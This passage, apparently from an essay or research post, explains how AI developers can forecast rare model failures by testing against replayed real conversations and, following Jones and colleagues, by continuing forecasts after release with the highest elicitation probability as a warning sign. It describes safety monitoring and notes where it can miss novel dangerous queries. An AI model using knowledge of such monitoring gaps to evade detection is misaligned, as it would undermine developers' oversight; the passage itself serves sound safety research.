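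Developers can test forecasts of rare failures better than outsiders can, because they have the model's weights and a stream of real queries. OpenAI, for example, could use its replayed conversations as the test set for a forecast, then check the forecast against the first months of deployment. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to forecast after release and treating the highest elicitation probability seen so far as a warning sign. The forecast would then include new kinds of query as users began to send them, and the developer could see the risk rising before the first failure, unless the most dangerous queries were also the first of their kind.
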